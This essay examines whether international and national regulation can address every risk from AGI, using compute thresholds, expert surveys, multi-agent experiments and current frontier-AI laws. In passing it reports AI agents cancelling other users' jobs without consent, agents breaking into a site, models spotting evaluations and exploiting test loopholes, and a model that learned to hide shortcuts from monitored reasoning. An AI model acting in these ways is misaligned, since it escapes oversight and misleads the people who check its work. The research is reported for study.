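# Can Global Regulation Address Every Risk from Artificial General Intelligence?

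## The claim and the five conditions it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of human cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Either could cause harm across borders, and people have argued for well over a decade about whether law could contain it. *Regulation and AI Risk*, a short history of that debate on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, covers proposals made long before today's systems existed. In 2012, Roman Yampolskiy and Joshua Fox proposed that review boards, like those that oversee university medical research, should vet AGI projects. In 2010, John McGinnis argued that governments should leave AGI research unregulated and fund safe projects, partly because regulation would have to be global to succeed and nations might race each other.

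The most ambitious position in this debate is that international regulation could address every risk from AGI. Whether this is true depends first on what "regulation", "address" and "every" mean, and then on facts about states, companies and machines.

### Terms and instruments

Nobody has settled where AGI begins. Anthony Aguirre writes for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies. In *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of Keep the Future Human, he concedes that no existing definition will get everyone to agree on whether or when AGI exists. Campaigners' definitions of superintelligence often include loss of control. US senator Bernie Sanders, quoted in Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), wants a permanent ban on an artificial mind "capable of operating independently beyond our control". A machine could outperform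 people at every cognitive task and still obey them, so a ban in Sanders's words would cover fewer systems than a ban on everything that meets the plain definition above.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Its developer may keep the trained parameters (the numbers that determine what the model does) on its own servers and sell access to the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot turn off the copies.

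Regulators looking for a numerical trigger for rules have mostly looked at computation. A compute threshold is the amount of training computation above which a legal duty or ban applies. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. Keep the Future Human proposes mandatory reporting of any model above 10^25 FLOP, a one followed by 25 zeros, and a hard cap at 10^27. A cluster of chips that sustained 10^20 operations a second would take about 116 days to reach that cap. Aguirre favors computation because officials can count and audit it, and because the chips are scarce and very hard to make. He also calls it a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and either proxy can be inaccurate.

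Four kinds of instrument are called AI regulation. A treaty binds the countries that join it, which must then impose its terms on companies through their own laws. A national law applied abroad reaches foreign companies because they do business in the country that passed it. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, complained to Congress about a "Brussels Effect", in which European rules put pressure on American developers. A technical standard is a specification that has no legal force until a law or a contract adopts it. One example is the common method for counting FLOP that Aguirre proposes the US standards agency NIST draw up. A voluntary pledge is a promise that no court will enforce.

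In *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman (2021) assigns a role to most of these. He would leave day-to-day risk management largely to industry standards, because best practice changes faster than anyone can write laws. Treaties would set a few red lines, such as those against weaponised or uncontainable AI, and states would do most of the enforcement because they can compel compliance. He reads nuclear history as showing that good norms are "necessary but not sufficient". If he is right, a claim about global regulation is mainly a claim about treaties and the national laws that implement them.

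### What "address" and "every" can mean

In the weakest sense, a rule addresses a risk if it mentions it. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal with more than 200 prominent signatories, warns of engineered pandemics, large-scale disinformation, human rights abuses and the loss of human control. A treaty could address all of these risks in the weakest sense by listing them in its preamble, without changing anything in practice. The signatories want governments to go further by prohibiting specific uses and behaviours and enforcing those prohibitions.

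At the other extreme, a rule addresses a risk only if it removes that risk. Even the strictest drafters do not promise that. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, would halt progress towards superintelligence, but its preamble expresses the conviction that its measures "will reduce the chance of human extinction".

The sense worth arguing about lies between the two, where a rule reduces a risk to an acceptable level. That level depends on the stakes. A law that stopped two thirds of AI-assisted fraud would count as a success almost anywhere, but a treaty that removed only two thirds of the chance of human extinction would not. There is also no agreed scale for judging what is acceptable. Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, points out that experts already disagree about what counts as harm, and he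 expects countries to agree even less on which harms should come first.

"Every risk" also covers much more than "the gravest risks". In *Artificial Intelligence*, The Elders, a group of former heads of state and other senior figures, name risks including deadlier warfare, misinformation, mass unemployment, environmental damage, inequality, and AI-enabled nuclear and biological weapons. Systems well short of superintelligence could contribute to all of these, so most would remain even if everyone obeyed a ban on superintelligence. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* makes a similar distinction between what governments must prevent, chiefly a runaway to superintelligence, and what they must manage, the powerful general systems that already exist and come with "many gray areas".

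### What advocates claim and sceptics deny

Andrea Miotti, who founded and runs the campaign group ControlAI, makes the boldest case for a treaty. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026), he calls an international prohibition the only solution to the threat, because he sees no technical way for people to stay in control of AI vastly more capable than themselves. He thinks states could monitor a ban, since advanced chips come from a handful of firms and the largest data centres are visible from space, and could respond to violations with export controls, sanctions or intelligence cooperation. But he warns that within a few years, superintelligence could require so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible. He therefore urges governments, in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), to act without waiting for another warning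 shot.

Aguirre also wants a prohibition, but he calls his own scheme of computation limits "far from a full solution" to the governance of AI. In September 2026, leaders at the United Nations called for reining in the race to superintelligence. Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls for pacing and coordination but added that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

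Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, and Ahmet Üzümcü, who once led the international body that polices the ban on chemical weapons, argue in *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI* (2026) that humanity has governed global risks before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do the same for AI. Robinson had already rejected voluntary agreements between companies and a few nations, and called through The Elders for "binding, globally agreed regulations". The Elders see the whole problem as a failure of political leadership, "not a technical challenge". They list the widest range of risks among the advocates, but they aim only for AI to become "primarily a force for good", which would still allow a good deal of harm.

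On the other side, Thierer says that control by a global regulatory authority would be "both unwise and unlikely to work". He thinks it is unlikely to work because states will not give up capabilities that their adversaries are developing, and because no surveillance system could cover every place where someone might do risky research. He thinks it is unwise because it would replace one danger with another, which he calls risk substitution. A state that freezes its own capabilities is exposed to rivals that do not, and a government could use a surveillance system strong enough to police AI to repress people. He grants that treaties can deal with some malicious uses. For the rest, he would rely on constant communication between governments and developers and on "soft law", meaning informal norms and agreements.

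Thierer has not softened his position since that 2023 study. In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) say the key to global safety is continued American leadership in AI innovation. After Sanders and Congressman Greg Casar introduced their bill to ban superintelligence, Thierer and a colleague attacked it as a plan for comprehensive government control of advanced computing in the R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

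None of these advocates says that regulation could deal with every risk. Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, perhaps comes closest in RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, where he calls prohibition a "sure-shot way" to keep humanity in control of AI, but that is a claim about one risk. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) believe the proposal in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be technically sufficient to forestall superintelligence if states implemented it today, though advances in AI could weaken it and the political will does not yet exist. Other supporters of restraint ask for less. The AI Futures Project, a research group, thinks people cannot prevent superintelligence and should try to delay it until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). In *On restraining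 AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) treats the capacity to hold back development as one of three things that safety depends on, alongside progress in making AI safe and the ability to evaluate risk.

The strongest form of the claim is easier to find in critics' descriptions than in the proposals themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes Miotti's treaty as a "rather draconian solution to all these problems". The problems just before that line concern how far the United States should share its most powerful models with allies, whereas Miotti was writing about extinction.

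### The five conditions

For a rule to bring a given risk down to an acceptable level, five things have to be true of that risk:

1. Someone can write a rule that would be sufficient if everyone obeyed it.
2. The rule binds everyone able to cause the harm.
3. Someone detects breaches.
4. Someone stops breaches before the harm is done.
5. The rule creates no danger comparable to the one it reduces.

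Most of these conditions come from the advocates' own reasoning. Aguirre wants hard, unambiguous limits because inspectors cannot check a vague rule and courts cannot enforce one. He also wants the ban on superintelligence to be international, since a developer can get round a local ban by moving. ControlAI's *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* likewise argues that a plan cannot prevent superintelligence if it leaves adversaries free to build it. *If Anyone Builds It* recognises in the preamble to its treaty that the treaty's stability depends on the ability to verify what every party is doing.

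The timing of enforcement deserves more attention. Most law acts after harm has occurred, through fines and damages, and for most harms that is enough because the prospect of paying deters people. It does little good against irreversible harm. Sanctions that take a year to have an effect would come too late to interrupt a four-month training run.

The condition about new dangers comes from the sceptics and is the same as Thierer's idea of risk substitution. Advocates answer part of it. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?* argues that governments already have the power to ban dangerous technology, and that one more ban would not bring totalitarianism, just as nuclear arms treaties did not.

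Detection and enforcement would hardly matter if everyone obeyed willingly. Browne and Miotti both argue that no state has an interest in anybody building a machine that no one can control. That argument can persuade only governments that believe the machine would be uncontrollable. A government that expects to control it has a strong reason to build it first, and even one that fears losing control will want proof that its rivals are complying.

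### Why one failure is enough, and what 90% adds up to

The claim that global regulation can address every risk is false if any of the five conditions fails for even one risk. Dealing with 99 risks out of 100 would support only the weaker claim that regulation can address most risks. That weaker claim can be true even if most of the expected harm remains. Suppose there are ten risks, nine of which carry one unit of expected harm each, while the tenth carries 91. A treaty system that handles only the first nine addresses most of the risks but only 9% of the expected harm.

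Partial success also shrinks quickly when several conditions have to hold together. Suppose, again as an invention, that the risk is criminals using AI to design a toxin, and that writing the rule, binding the actors, detecting breaches and stopping them each succeed for 90% of it. The rule fits 90% of the ways the harm could come about. People whom the rule binds account for 90% of that portion, which leaves 81% of the original risk within the law's reach. Inspectors notice nine tenths of this, or about 73%, and the authorities step in soon enough in nine cases out of ten that they notice:

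0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

The rule removes about 66% of the risk. The other 34% is the residual risk, which remains when a rule works as well as anyone can expect. Each of the four would have to succeed for about 97.4% of the risk to remove 90% overall, and for about 99.7% to remove 99%.

The calculation underestimates regulation in one respect, because it assumes that everyone bound by the rule would break it unless someone intervened. If voluntary compliance removed 80% of the risk from those people, and inspectors had to deal only with the rest, the rule would remove about 78% of the original risk. Any new danger that enforcement creates must be subtracted. If that danger equaled a fifth of the original risk, the net reduction in the simple case would fall from 66% to 46%.

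The figure of 66% also assumes independence, meaning that the failure of one condition for some part of the risk doesn't change the chance that the others fail there. Without that assumption, the same four values of 90% could give any result from 60% to 90%. The result is 60% when each 10% gap falls on a different part of the risk, for a total gap of 40%, and 90% when all the gaps fall on the same part. Real cases can move the result either way. A state that refuses to join a treaty will probably refuse its inspectors as well, so those gaps overlap, and the remaining risk comes from the least cooperative government. But a strict rule may fit the danger better and drive states away, while a simple threshold on computation is easy to check but fits the danger loosely.

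The conditions are likely to weaken together over time, because cheaper chips and more efficient algorithms work against all of them. These advances make old compute thresholds too high, give more people access to the technology, let it run in clusters too small to notice, and shorten the time between a breach and its result. If success on each of these four conditions fell from 90% to 70%, the share of the risk removed would fall from 66% to 24%.

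## Which risks have a rule, and which are hard to write rules for

A rule needs at least an act to forbid or require and a party to hold responsible for it. AI risks vary widely in whether they involve a clear act or a responsible party. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of 24 kinds of risk, which MIT's AI Risk Repository distilled from 1,725 risks in 74 earlier frameworks. For a lawmaker's purposes, most of the 24 fall into four groups: misuse, misaligned systems, accidents, and harms that build up from many lawful choices.

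### An act to forbid and a party to blame

Misuse is the easiest risk to write rules for. Most countries already treat writing malware or making a nerve agent as a crime, and courts can punish a person who uses AI to do either. Lawmakers can also require developers, for example, to test whether a model gives real help with weapons and to block that help. Rules are harder to write when the same request can serve good or bad ends, since a security team and a thief both want to know where a program is weak. They are harder still to write when the government that makes the law is the one misusing AI.

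A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers did not intend. The threat of prison does not deter a machine, so the rule has to apply to the people who build and run it, before it does any damage. A simple rule would ban something easy to identify, such as a training run above Aguirre's proposed cap on computation. A more precise rule would let developers proceed once they had shown that a system was safe, but that works only if engineers know how to show it.

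Accidents can happen without anyone intending harm, as when a hospital's software misses a disease and a patient dies. Lawmakers usually set a standard of care and make companies pay for falling short of it, as they do with cars and medicines, and seldom try to forbid each error. People mostly argue about who should pay, because the developer of the model, the firm that built a product on it and the hospital all contributed. Saeri and colleagues judge that experts' disagreement about responsibility, including where in the supply chain liability should fall, is largely about values, so more data would not settle it.

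It is hard to write rules for harms that build up from many lawful choices, because there is no single act to ban or culprit to punish. An insurer that replaces 200 clerks with software breaks no law and adds too little to national unemployment to matter. Power can concentrate in one company because millions of customers each picked the best product. A law against every such choice would ban most ordinary commerce.

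The groups of risks overlap. Saeri and colleagues keep a separate category for "dangerous capabilities", which could cause mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident. This category suits lawmakers because a ban on releasing any model that can design a pathogen works the same way whether a person or the model itself would have caused the harm.

### What existing documents cover

Mylius, Slattery and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, tried to find out which risks lawmakers have written about. They used more than 950 documents from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards kept by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). There were too many to read closely, so they used a language model. According to CSET, they compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents, then chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify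 the rest.

CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) reports that an April 2026 update brought the total to more than 1,000 documents. The model rated each document as having no, minimal or good coverage of each risk. A newsletter summary with the same title explains that the researchers had replaced a five-point scale with this more reliable one and rewritten the prompts to make the model less overconfident. The ratings measure how fully a document addresses a risk, not how many of the relevant actors it binds.

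The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that documents cover five risks most often: security vulnerabilities and attacks, governance failure, lack of capability or robustness, loss of privacy, and lack of transparency. The fewest documents cover AI welfare and rights, risks from multiple interacting agents, the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort, centralisation of power, and environmental harm. Except for governance failure, the best-covered risks are all faults in a particular system with a particular owner, while the least-covered risks, except for AI welfare, all involve many parties who each contribute a little.

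TechTarget, a trade publisher, similarly argues that governments focus on security threats because it is easier to identify them and to decide who should handle them. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, co-founder of the AI governance company Trustible, told TechTarget that a perfectly secure model can still be the wrong tool for deciding whom to hire.

The mapping can't support much more than that. Most of the documents are American, in English and federal, which is a serious weakness for a question about global regulation. In *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, the Emerging Technology Observatory, the CSET unit that runs the archive, looked at 147 AI-related laws that Congress enacted between January 2020 and March 2025. Most came from annual defence acts and concerned national security. The language model also tends to record coverage wherever a document uses the vocabulary of governance.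 The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns readers not to rely on the high score for "governance failure" at all, and a systematic validation study was still under way when the Initiative described its snapshot of 23 March 2026.

A high coverage score also doesn't mean that a law is in force, because the score includes bills that failed. Of the documents that the model classed as binding law, the MIT AI Risk Initiative counts 43% as enacted and 46% as defunct, and the rest are proposals.

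Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation* explains that AGORA excludes laws of general application, such as securities regulation, civil rights law and the law of civil wrongs, unless a document adapts them to AI. This exclusion is the archive's most important limit. It also applies to competition, tax and employment laws that never mention AI, which a government would use first against concentrated power or mass unemployment. The low scores therefore show only that few AI-specific documents deal with these harms, and other laws may still apply to them.

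### How dangerous experts think the neglected risks are

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each round, the experts saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their minds. Each expert estimated severity only for risks in their own field, dividing 100 percentage points among five levels from negligible to catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation.

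On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, if organisations and governments carried on as they were and added no new measures against AI risk. (The abstract has "more than 10%" and the results have "at least 10%", so the weaker wording is the safe one.) They also estimated the chances in a world where governments and organisations made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Five of the risks for which Saeri and colleagues report the change are these:

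| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Races between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts also expected environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) to stay above 10% with pragmatic measures in place, and they expected no risk to fall below 5%. Three of the five risks they expected to stay above 10% are harms without a single culprit, and two of those, centralisation of power and environmental harm, are among the least covered in the MIT mapping.

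These percentages are weak evidence of how likely the disasters are, though they are decent evidence of what specialists worry about. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and as few as 34 of them rated some of the risks. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% for catastrophe by 2030, but they used a much higher threshold, such as 800 million deaths. A very expensive run of cybercrime could meet the threshold in this survey. When Saeri and colleagues piloted the scale, they had to raise the financial threshold from $10 billion because some risks already cost more than that every year. The experts may also have imagined quite different policies when they read "pragmatic", and nobody asked them about a strong global treaty.

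Saeri and colleagues attribute much of the remaining risk to market structure and to the way economic and political power reinforce each other, and safeguards inside a model address neither.

### Harm from interacting agents

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out tasks on its own. When several agents work together, they can cause harm that no single agent would have caused. This was one of the least covered risks in the mapping, and two experiments from 2026 help show what a rule for it would need.

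*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model. One task was to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient or less. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and money. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and even treating only 27 of those at $4,000 each and discharging everyone else at $500 would cost an average of $1,445 a patient.

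Teams of agents chose money more often than lone agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the experiment, the team's program detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the lone agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and at most about 5 for two weaker models. But on the task of building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models' gaps were between 12 and 17 points. A regulator who tested a model alone, or in a team on one task, would have learned little about how it behaves in a team on a different task.

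On the sepsis task, most of the safety gap between lone agents and teams came from what psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. Coders kept to their own modules, so teams tested the assembled program less often, noticed fewer of the patients it would have killed, and were less likely to fix the problem when they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues estimate that lone agents scored 24 points higher on safety than teams on average, and that the gap shrank to 4 points after accounting for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to repair it. The link was much weaker for the news recommender, where it held consistently for only one model.

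A rule for this case looks feasible, because a single company runs all nine agents and can answer for them, but it is hard to know what the rule should require. Srinivasan and colleagues found that neither ordinary reviews nor safety-focused reviews among the agents reliably closed the gap, though a lawmaker might well have required such reviews because human firms use them. The best results came when one agent had authority over the safety of the whole program and the manager wrote down the safety requirements at the start. Even that combination left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short on the news task, and nobody has yet tried it on models from other companies.

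Agents are harder to regulate by law when they belong to different people. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) built 77 scenarios in which users' requests competed for a shared resource: a computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, or a queue for merging code. Teams in which each user had their own agent did worse in all four settings than a single coordinator that served everyone. With the shared computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved 30% of the best possible result, compared with 64% for the coordinator. In the clinic, when the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams running on GPT-5.6-sol both found an urgent patient a slot in time and rebooked the person they displaced in 57% of cases, compared with 93% for the coordinator.

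None of these agents needed to do anything that a court would recognise as wrong. Many did nothing. As teams working with the shared budget grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Agents placing group orders often checked out before reading a message that mattered. GPT and Qwen agents came closer to a breach when they stopped or cut back other users' computing jobs without consent, which happened between four and seven times per run. A rule could forbid this, although the runs in which it happened usually scored higher.

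In most of these settings, rules can still apply to whoever runs the clinic, the code repository or the ordering app. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed group orders with a software check that blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. With the check, 73% of the Opus 5 runs honoured the user's request, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. Clearer booking instructions raised Opus 5 teams in the clinic from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator. But measures that worked in one setting often failed in another. For example, a lead agent improved results with the computing budget but made almost no difference to group orders. This favours giving operators of shared services a general duty to prevent foreseeable failures, and letting them choose how, over passing a statute that lists particular safeguards.

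Such a duty can't be assigned to anyone when agents meet on the open internet and no operator is in charge. Paliskara and colleagues warn that systems that arise on their own may have no team lead. They cite a real incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but the duty would have been easier to assign there because one company was running the agents.

### Gradual disempowerment

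The hardest risk to write rules for may be one in which every AI system works as intended. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could permanently lose control of its future through small improvements in AI, without a sudden takeover or any system plotting against people.

The argument starts with two reasons why economies, states and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. People influence these systems deliberately by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and the systems need people to function. Payment for labour has stood at around 60% of US economic output for more than a century, and consumer spending is around 70%, so businesses depend on people both to make things and to buy them. If AI does the work more cheaply, households stop receiving wages and strikes lose their power. Firms that insist on close human oversight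 lose business to firms that don't. The companies that gain can then spend their money on shaping policy and public opinion, which makes it easier to reduce human involvement further.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable and may even grow richer, but they have less and less say over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, so people struggle to afford necessities and could eventually go extinct.

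Nobody along this path breaks a rule, whether it's a firm automating its accounts department, a ministry letting software draft its decisions or a person who prefers an AI companion. Kulveit and colleagues hold that making individual systems do what their designers want isn't enough, so a law against misaligned AI would not help much. A cap on capabilities would slow the process, because machines can't displace people from jobs they are unable to do, but a ban on superintelligence alone would leave much of the danger in place.

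How likely any of this is remains open. The steady labour share that Kulveit and colleagues cite reflects how things have worked so far and shows no sign of the decline they fear. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that gradual accounts assume uninterrupted technological progress. A society that saw the trend early could try to interrupt it, for example through law.

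### Taxes, competition law, labour policy and liability

Governments already regulate harms for which no one person is to blame. Driving one more car breaks no law, so governments limit smog through fuel taxes and emission standards. Saeri and colleagues take the same approach to AI, assigning the structural risks to competition policy, labour protections and similar arrangements. If they are right, the missing rules may already exist in laws that the MIT mapping did not cover.

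Liability is the weakest of these tools against gradual disempowerment. It suits the sepsis program and the clinic's calendar, because a patient can identify both an injury and the organisation that caused it. A clerk who loses a job to lawful competition has no one to sue. Lawmakers could create a claim, but they would have to decide how much of the fall in wages each of ten thousand automating firms caused.

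Competition law is better suited to dealing with concentrated power. Authorities can block mergers, break up a dominant company or force it to open its services to rivals. But they cannot stop machines from replacing people, and may even speed this up. Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition puts firms that keep humans in charge at a disadvantage. Ten competing AI companies would spread power more widely than one, but would probably automate the economy faster.

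Labour policy could slow the replacement of workers by AI. Kulveit and colleagues note that employers of people pay social contributions and obey rules on wages and safety, while AI systems carry few such costs. Removing that bias would be a sensible first step, but falling AI prices would soon outweigh it. Suppose a worker costs $50,000 a year and software that does the same job costs $5,000. A tax would have to be 900% of the software's price to make them equally expensive. If the price then fell to $500, the rate would have to rise to 9,900%. A country that imposed this tax alone would also lose its export markets to countries that didn't, so the tax would need something close to a global agreement.

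A government could instead let AI do the work and tax the profits to pay for a basic income. That would address most of the fear of poverty, but it would do less to protect citizens' political influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded mainly by AI profits would have little incentive to represent citizens whose labour it no longer taxes. Oil states are an imperfect test of this. Many governments that live on oil revenue do not let voters remove them, though Norway, which was already a democracy when it found oil, remained one. Every oil state so far has still needed people to staff its army and police, whereas AI might end that dependence.

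These tools can therefore address a good part of the diffuse harm, especially lost income and monopoly. It is unknown whether any combination of them would preserve human influence, and Kulveit and colleagues say of their own proposals that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment". A rule that would stop it may be possible, but anyone who claims regulation can address every risk is relying on a rule that nobody has written. Voters and workers would have to demand that rule, and they have more leverage now than they would once disempowerment was well advanced.

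## Whether the law's technical demands can be met

A rule that requires something engineers cannot do will fail even if every company tries in good faith to obey it. Three laws make technical demands on the developers of frontier models: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Companies can meet most of these demands, mainly because the laws require them to follow and publish a procedure. The laws specify much less about how safe the resulting model must be.

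### What the three laws require

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation that triggers the duties | more than 10^25 FLOP | more than 10^26 operations | more than 10^26 operations |
| Revenue test for the heaviest duties | none | over $500 million a year | over $500 million a year |
| Main duties | test the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, keep it secure | publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each model | publish a safety framework |
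| Deadline for reporting incidents | "without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours |

The European duties are the most demanding. Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to do large-scale harm across the EU. Providers must test these models with standardised, up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, published by the European Commission, explains that most of the relevant providers have signed a code of practice that details these duties, and that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that fall short.

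SB 53 leaves more to the companies. It covers catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California State Assembly describes as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Large developers must explain whether and how they assess and manage such risks, but the law sets no particular standard, so a developer could comply by honestly following a minimal framework. The framework must cover governance, cybersecurity and the risks of using models inside the company, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and companies may black out trade secrets. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

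The law shows this restraint because AI changes so quickly that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting for evidence may leave people unprotected, as GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains. SB 53 is meant to produce that evidence. It lets companies design their own precautions and gives public bodies some power to check their claims. California may soon require more, since the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards.

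A developer can always publish a framework, but it can report only the incidents that somebody notices. SB 53's 15-day reporting deadline runs from discovery, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes. One of the incidents the statute lists is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, and a developer that is successfully deceived won't know there is anything to report.

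Security is harder to demonstrate. A company can hire people to break in, but if they fail, it learns only that those people failed with the time and money they had. Compliance with the duty to assess and mitigate systemic risk is even harder to demonstrate, because the AI Act sets no numerical limit on the remaining risk and the code of practice lets each provider set its own criteria for acceptable risk. A provider can show that it carried out an assessment, but there is no agreed method for showing that the assessment was right.

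### What a test can establish

Developers have serious ways of testing for dangerous abilities. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one for biological weapons. Novices attempt a simulation of the key steps of an attack, some with access to a model and some without, and the developer measures how much the model raises their success rate. A large increase is clear evidence that the model helped. A small increase or none is harder to interpret, because the model may be unable to help, the novices may have asked it badly, or the simulation may have left out the step where help would have mattered.

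The same imbalance affects almost all safety testing, since a test can show that a model has a dangerous ability but not that it lacks one. Even when a model passes *n* independent trials without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be close to one in 1,000, so a service that answers 100 million requests a day might fail up to 100,000 times daily. To bring that limit down to one failure a day, testers would need about 300 million clean trials. The result would hold only if the trials resembled real use, and attackers look for requests that the testers did not think of.

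The International AI Safety Report 2026, written for governments by a large panel of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before release. The report also finds that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a system will behave afterwards. This is a central problem for Article 55, which depends on such tests.

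*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives a small example of how an AI agent's performance can change between settings. Anthropic let its model Claude run an office vending machine, where it lost money by selling metal cubes below cost. An improved version did much better in the company's own offices. When the *Wall Street Journal* installed the same system in its headquarters, the machine lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. The paper argues that the AI Act's performance measures for high-risk systems (accuracy, consistency and robustness) suit agents poorly, because an agent takes a long series of actions in surroundings that nobody fully specified.

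Tests also become less useful as models improve. Scores on MMLU, once a standard exam for language models, rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 in 2020 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so a model can't legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting their results. If a law had adopted MMLU as its measure in 2020, regulators could no longer use it to distinguish between frontier models. The AI Act avoids this mistake by referring to the "state of the art", but someone must then decide what that is.

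The funder Open Philanthropy warned in 2025 that capability evaluations were not on track to fill the role that governments and companies expected of them. The field is short of people as well as methods. The EU's AI Office can demand access to a model, including its source code, and appoint outside experts to examine it. But *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small and the pool of qualified independent evaluators as even smaller. The group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. More staff would improve the testing, but it still couldn't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

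### A penalty that hid the shortcuts

A training run at Google suggests why it could go wrong if legislators tried to get round these difficulties by requiring a measurable improvement in conduct. Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this reasoning, often with another model's help, to catch misbehaviour. In the training run, which Google described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the written reasoning as well.

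Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training had taught the model, at least in part, to stop writing about its shortcuts. Google gave this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

An inspector who counted admitted shortcuts would have recorded a large improvement, and a law requiring that count to fall would have given every developer a reason to repeat Google's accident on purpose. Google noticed the problem because it had another way to find the shortcuts, and a regulator would need one too. This single training run does not show that every safety measure fails in this way, but it does show that a number can stop being useful as soon as training puts pressure on it, and a legal target would create strong pressure.

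### Thresholds on computation

All three laws determine which models to cover mainly by the computation used to train them, which can be measured even if nobody can measure danger reliably. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, although its provider can contest this and the Commission can designate a smaller model. According to the National Law Review, SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. The New York act uses the same figure.

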